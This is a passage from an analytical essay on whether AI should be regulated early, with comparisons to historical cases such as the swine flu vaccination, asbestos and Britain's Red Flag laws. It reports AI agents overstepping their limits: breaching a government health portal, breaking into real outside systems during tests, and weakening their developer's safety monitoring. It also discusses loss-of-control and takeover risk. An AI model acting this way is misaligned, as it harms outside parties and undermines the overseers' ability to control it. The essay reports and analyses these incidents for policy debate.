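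Product certification has also reached AI without a law requiring it. UL Solutions, which grew out of the laboratory that American fire insurers once supported, now certifies products with AI built into them. A manufacturer may want the mark because shops and business customers trust it. Certification could work well for an appliance that might injure its owner, but it offers much less protection against a frontier model that might help someone attack strangers.

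The frameworks that the states now require also began as voluntary documents. Anthropic published one in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. The states then wrote the practice into law, much as they had with the engineers' boiler code. This is good evidence that regulators can borrow useful rules from companies, though it doesn't show whether the companies would have kept to them without a law.

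In *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, Edesess (2026) thinks that an industry consortium should write the standards first and that government rules should follow once there is some experience. His example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public and give it to about 50 technology firms so they could fix the software flaws it had found. He doubts that any regulator could have foreseen the problem and written a rule requiring this in time.

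He's probably right about the detailed rule. But nothing obliged Anthropic to hold the model back, or would have obliged a competitor that reached the same point first. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It argued that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful rivals carried on.

That reasoning is not obviously wrong. North and South had the same problem with their boilers, where the company that paid for safety lost business to the one that didn't. But the promise lasted only until keeping it looked expensive, which was the situation it had been written for. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited the decision when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Public criticism was the main penalty, because under SB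 53 Anthropic could change its framework as long as it gave its reasons.

### The White House Accord

The federal government chose a voluntary scheme too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

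The Accord initially had no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in October and agreed on deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Board reviews also have a January deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

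The companies have to hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. An auditor who starts early could at least help work out what the standards should be. This is a smaller version of the European problem.

The Accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The first deadline had not yet passed in early December, so the Accord offers no evidence yet on whether companies keep such promises. It does show that voluntary AI safety standards have mostly appeared when a government was asking for them, as happened with American railway time.

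### Did AI make a sudden leap?

 

Ball argued in 2024 that waiting would be fatal only if models suddenly became catastrophic, nobody controlled them, and governments stayed indifferent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the best evidence on the first condition. It tests whether models can break into simulated company networks unaided. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed, against a small, weakly defended network.

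On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra initial access. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards.

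A pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about 4 percent of its attacks (0.9³⁰). At 99 percent it will finish about 74 percent. The model's skill has improved modestly, but the jump is real for victims because only the attack's success matters to them.

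These results support the advocates of early rules, and also Ball, who had found this condition the most believable of the three. They don't show that a catastrophe has happened or is close, since real networks have people defending them. Anyone who followed the tests had about eight months' warning, which supports the people who want governments to build their ability to test before writing detailed rules.

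In the debate that Shapira moderated, Ball expected general safety standards for AI models to develop over a decade or more, far longer than these eight months. His opponent, Max Tegmark of MIT, asked whether superintelligence might arrive first, and Ball agreed that it might.

### Did companies keep control?

Ball expected companies with closed models to notice misuse because they can monitor their customers. But in most of the 2026 incidents, there was no malicious customer, and the models went too far while doing work the companies had given them.

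By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September. In others, agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

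Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

Nobody intended these break-ins, which counts against Ball's prediction to 80,000 Hours that a rogue AI was unlikely to "just happen" and that someone would have to make one on purpose. Tegmark's reply to him in the debate also looks stronger now. Ball said that no large developer would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, and Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known. Anthropic similarly didn't know that its test was connected to the internet.

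But the incidents were much less serious than the loss of control that Tegmark fears. The reported damage was small, and the models were overdoing an assigned task, not pursuing a plan of their own against people. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control, if governments do nothing, above 90 percent. A few incidents can't settle a disagreement that large. They do show that companies can lose track of a model before its release, when rules for released products don't yet apply.

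### Were governments indifferent?

Ball thought governments would respond within the 6 to 18 months that a dangerous model might take to spread. The count in the table starts in April 2026, when Mythos beat the first test network.

| Measure | Date | Months after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 4 |
| White House Accord, voluntary | September 2026 | 5 |
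| Outside auditors under the Accord, voluntary | December 2026 | 8 |
| New York and Illinois laws take effect | January 2027 | 9 |
| Illinois requires independent audits | 2028 | At least 21 |

Ball was right that governments would care. The Accord came from an administration that dislikes regulating AI, and three large states passed similar laws. He was less right that caring would be enough, since the quickest American response was voluntary and compulsory audits will arrive after his window has closed.

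The EU's enforcement powers over AI models were the fastest measure in the table and the only one that lets a regulator keep a model off the market. They came from a law finished two years earlier. If the EU had waited to legislate until models could break into networks, it would still have been drafting in August 2026. This is the best evidence from these years for legislating early, though the same Act's high-risk rules are the best evidence against it. Those rules needed detailed standards that nobody had written, while the enforcement powers let officials examine a model and then decide.

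Those powers may still not cover the most important incidents. The Act exempts some research, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' internal tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

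## How often early rules are mistaken, and whether they are undone

Sceptics of early regulation expect inexperienced regulators to make mistakes, and the mistakes to last. Researchers have tried to check the first claim by counting needless rules and ignored warnings. These counts are less conclusive than either side suggests, partly because it can be hard to tell afterwards whether a rule was needless or successful.

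### Two kinds of error

A regulator makes a false positive by restricting something harmless and a false negative by permitting something harmful. Given the same evidence, a stricter regulator makes more false positives and fewer false negatives. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, thinks it makes sense to guard mainly against false positives in pure science, where nobody's welfare depends on the answer. This priority is harder to defend when people may get hurt.

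The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let A be the cost of restricting a harmless technology, B the cost of permitting a harmful one, and p the chance that the technology is harmful. If a restriction fully prevents the harm, it is worth having when

p > A / (A + B)

Suppose that restricting a harmless technology costs $1 billion and permitting a harmful one costs $9 billion, so that restriction makes sense above a 10 percent chance of harm. A regulator who faces 100 technologies, each with a 20 percent chance of harm, should restrict them all unless she has a cheaper way to find out more. About 80 of her restrictions will be needless, at a cost of $80 billion, but permitting everything would cost about $180 billion. A high share of needless rules therefore doesn't prove that regulators are too strict, and a low share may mean that they are too lenient.

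### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks to compile 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk didn't exist.

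Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all 88 with a verdict on each.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
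| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false positives were restrictions on a product. From 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats but apparently doesn't in people. American officials were also slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The other two were a mass vaccination against swine flu and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. In both of these, officials overreacted to a threat, so they are weak evidence of how officials treat new technologies.

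Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that the fear of false positives is misplaced, because they count a rule as mistaken only when the science is fairly settled. If all 32 unclear cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the list. Genetically modified organisms are among the unclear cases, although the National Academies' later review of modified foods was reassuring.

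Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For dioxin, for example, they had treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of the danger. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

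The unclear cases could also turn out to be real risks. One of them is Teflon, which critics of health scares put on their own list in 2004. Manufacturers made it with PFAS, a group of chemicals that hardly break down in nature. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) presents PFAS as a failure of chemicals regulation and blames regulators for abandoning precaution in favour of risk assessment.

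No version of this count gives an error rate for rules in general, because the researchers started from complaints. If anything, a list compiled by critics should contain more mistakes than a random sample of rules, so the small number of proven mistakes is mildly reassuring, though critics can complain only about costs that someone has noticed.

### Was the swine flu programme a mistake?

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The pandemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated, and they suspended the programme.

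The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss that large, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent, ignoring side effects. Officials had good reason to think the chance was higher, so preparing was probably sensible even though it turned out to be unnecessary.

The decision to start injecting people is more doubtful. One of the government's advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept the option open, but some officials thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

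### Warnings that governments ignored

*Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency report whose first volume came out in 2001, documents the opposite error, regulating too late. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, governments in the report's 14 case studies failed to act on early warnings and sometimes on what the agency called "loud and late" ones. Asbestos is the best-known case. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999.

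The editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, and received no suitable examples. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because companies may not have bothered to reply.

The collection shows that false negatives can be terrible and can last a century, but it can't show how common they are, because the agency chose warnings that had come true. Nobody knows how many equally alarming warnings proved wrong. Asbestos also differs from an unprecedented technology because there were already sick workers to examine by 1898. The failure was mainly to ignore evidence, so even a sceptic who wants proof of harm before regulating could condemn it.

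### When lawsuits drove suppliers away

Many opponents of early regulation would rather let courts make companies pay for harm. Liability can also discourage useful products, as it did with medical implants.

In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in them and had far more money. Makers of silicone breast implants ran into similar trouble, and their suppliers were also sued. Large chemical companies earned little from implants, and several stopped selling materials to any implant maker.

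In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had obvious problems of their own. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by about 35 percent relative to other devices. In an earlier draft, they also found that American companies cut back relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This makes a general fall in demand a less likely explanation.

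The draft estimates that the missing devices represent a cost of at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure doesn't subtract the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused, so it isn't the net cost of the lawsuits.

Gans cites the result while warning that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could delay AI. The result is fair evidence that legal uncertainty can stop innovation, but the uncertainty came from lawsuits, so it counts against relying on courts at least as much as against regulation. Liability does not always have this effect. Galasso and Luo note that the two earlier large studies found more research or patenting, on average, where liability was higher, perhaps because it gives companies a reason to invent safer products. Their paper *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that lawsuits reduced launches of new devices in the affected categories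 but did not slow patenting.

The damage was greatest when a supplier faced a large, unpredictable bill for products that brought it little income. A company that rents computing power to hundreds of small AI start-ups could be in the same position, because a disaster would bankrupt the start-ups and leave their supplier to be sued. Dean Ball's plan to shield certified AI developers from lawsuits over misuse addresses a similar worry.

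### Britain's Red Flag laws

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 is the usual example of a harmful early rule. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people on horses.

Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, which weighed up to 14 tons and hauled loads or ploughed fields. Opponents had been using an 1861 law to get them banned from local roads in the daytime. Agnew found that the 1865 Act followed a campaign against those bans. Some farmers may have been better off with an engine that had to travel slowly behind a flag than with one that could travel only at night.

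Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, after 13 years, although someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead and some counties tried to keep the flag. The low speed limits applied to cars until November 1896, when a new law exempted vehicles under three tons and let them go up to 14 miles an hour. Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Flag* (2014) therefore calls it a mistake to think that the first London to Brighton run, held that month, celebrated the end of the Red Flag Act.

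The Act did restrict early motorists, because it covered any road vehicle not pulled by an animal. Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* describes an early Scottish car maker who argued in court that his vehicle wasn't a locomotive. The judge disagreed and fined him for driving in Glasgow during prohibited hours.

The law probably harmed British car-making for only about ten years, since there were no practical petrol cars until the mid-1880s. The steam carriages of the 1830s had largely disappeared before Parliament passed any of these laws. French and German companies did move ahead during those ten years, and critics blame the law for Britain losing its lead. But Britain differed from France and Germany in other ways too. *The Horseless Carriage* (2023), a local history by Worcester People and Places, also mentions Britain's successful railways and cheap coal.

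The rule almost certainly delayed British motoring, but how much it shrank the later industry is a guess. The Act is better evidence of a problem with definitions, because a precaution that made some sense for a 14-ton engine later applied to light cars, which hardly anyone in 1865 could have imagined.

### How long mistakes last

Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly. The cases above give mixed support for this, if we count the time from the original decision to the first substantial correction.

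| Decision | Began | Corrected | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | 1976 | 1976, when health officials suspended it | Under 1 |
| Suppliers' exposure to implant lawsuits | 1990 | 1998, when Congress exempted most of them | 8 |
| Refusal to extend food irradiation | 1968 | 1983, when the FDA allowed it for spices | 15 |
| Saccharin warning | 1977 | 2000, when Congress removed it | 23 |
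| Red Flag speed limits, for light vehicles | 1865 | 1896, when Parliament exempted them | 31 |

Correcting the implant problem took longer than the table shows, because patenting did not recover until four or five years after Congress acted. Errors made through the courts can therefore last as long as some regulatory errors.

Mistakes seem to last longer when only a legislature can fix them, as the contrast between the recombinant DNA guidelines and Europe's crop law suggests. Congress took 14 years to replace the weak steamboat inspections of 1838. But an agency's power to correct a mistake doesn't ensure a quick correction. The FDA could have approved more food irradiation at any time, but it waited largely for evidence and acted two years after the World Health Organization had reviewed the research.

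Dickinson and Frazier want AI laws to have expiry dates, and the Red Flag Act seems to have had one. UK Parliament records list it in debates in 1897, 1902 and 1912 on bills to continue expiring laws, which suggests that members kept renewing it for heavy engines. Its successor for cars, the Motor Car Act of 1903, set a 20 mph speed limit and was due to expire after three years, but Parliament kept it in force until the end of 1930.

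The US Congress let its ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it. But in 2006 it made permanent most of the surveillance powers that it had adopted with an expiry date after the attacks of September 2001. An expiry date forces a vote on whether to keep a rule, which helps the rule's opponents only if they can win that vote.

### Who influences the rules

A mistake may also last because somebody profits from it. George Stigler, one of the economists Cochrane relies on, tested this idea in 1971 using the weight limits that American states had set for lorries by the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries, and stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from lorries. Stigler also allowed for the quality of the roads, since poor roads could justify a strict limit.

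This is good evidence that industries influence the content of rules, but it doesn't show that a captured rule is always worse than none. America's largest meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 once they knew taxpayers would pay for it, partly because it restored confidence in their products. The law burdened their smaller competitors, but it also put inspectors into slaughterhouses that had been filthy.

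Industry influence can also produce false negatives. If an agency admits a hazard, the companies responsible may sue it and the public may complain that it isn't doing enough, so it has reasons to say nothing. Sceptics who expect capture should therefore expect regulators to be too lenient in some cases and too strict in others, depending on which companies benefit.

### Mistakes that nobody can count

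A rule that prevents a disaster can look unnecessary because the disaster never happens. If swine flu had returned in 1976 and the vaccine had stopped it early, few people would have died. To observers, the programme would have looked much like the failure it actually was, and some people would probably have called it a waste of money.

Needless restrictions also do harm, but that harm is probably harder to see than the harm from permitting a dangerous product, at least once the product's victims fall ill. Asbestos victims can be identified and have medical records, while a patient who would have benefited from an implant that nobody developed doesn't know what she missed, so she has no reason to complain.

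Researchers can partly correct for both problems by finding a comparison. Galasso and Luo could estimate the number of missing implant patents because other medical devices hadn't lost their suppliers. Historians could compare boiler explosions in countries with different rules.

Collections of past errors can't be used to compare permissive and strict rules for the largest risks. They contain only disasters that someone survived to record, so they can't show how often a permissive rule would lead to human extinction or how often a strict rule would prevent it.
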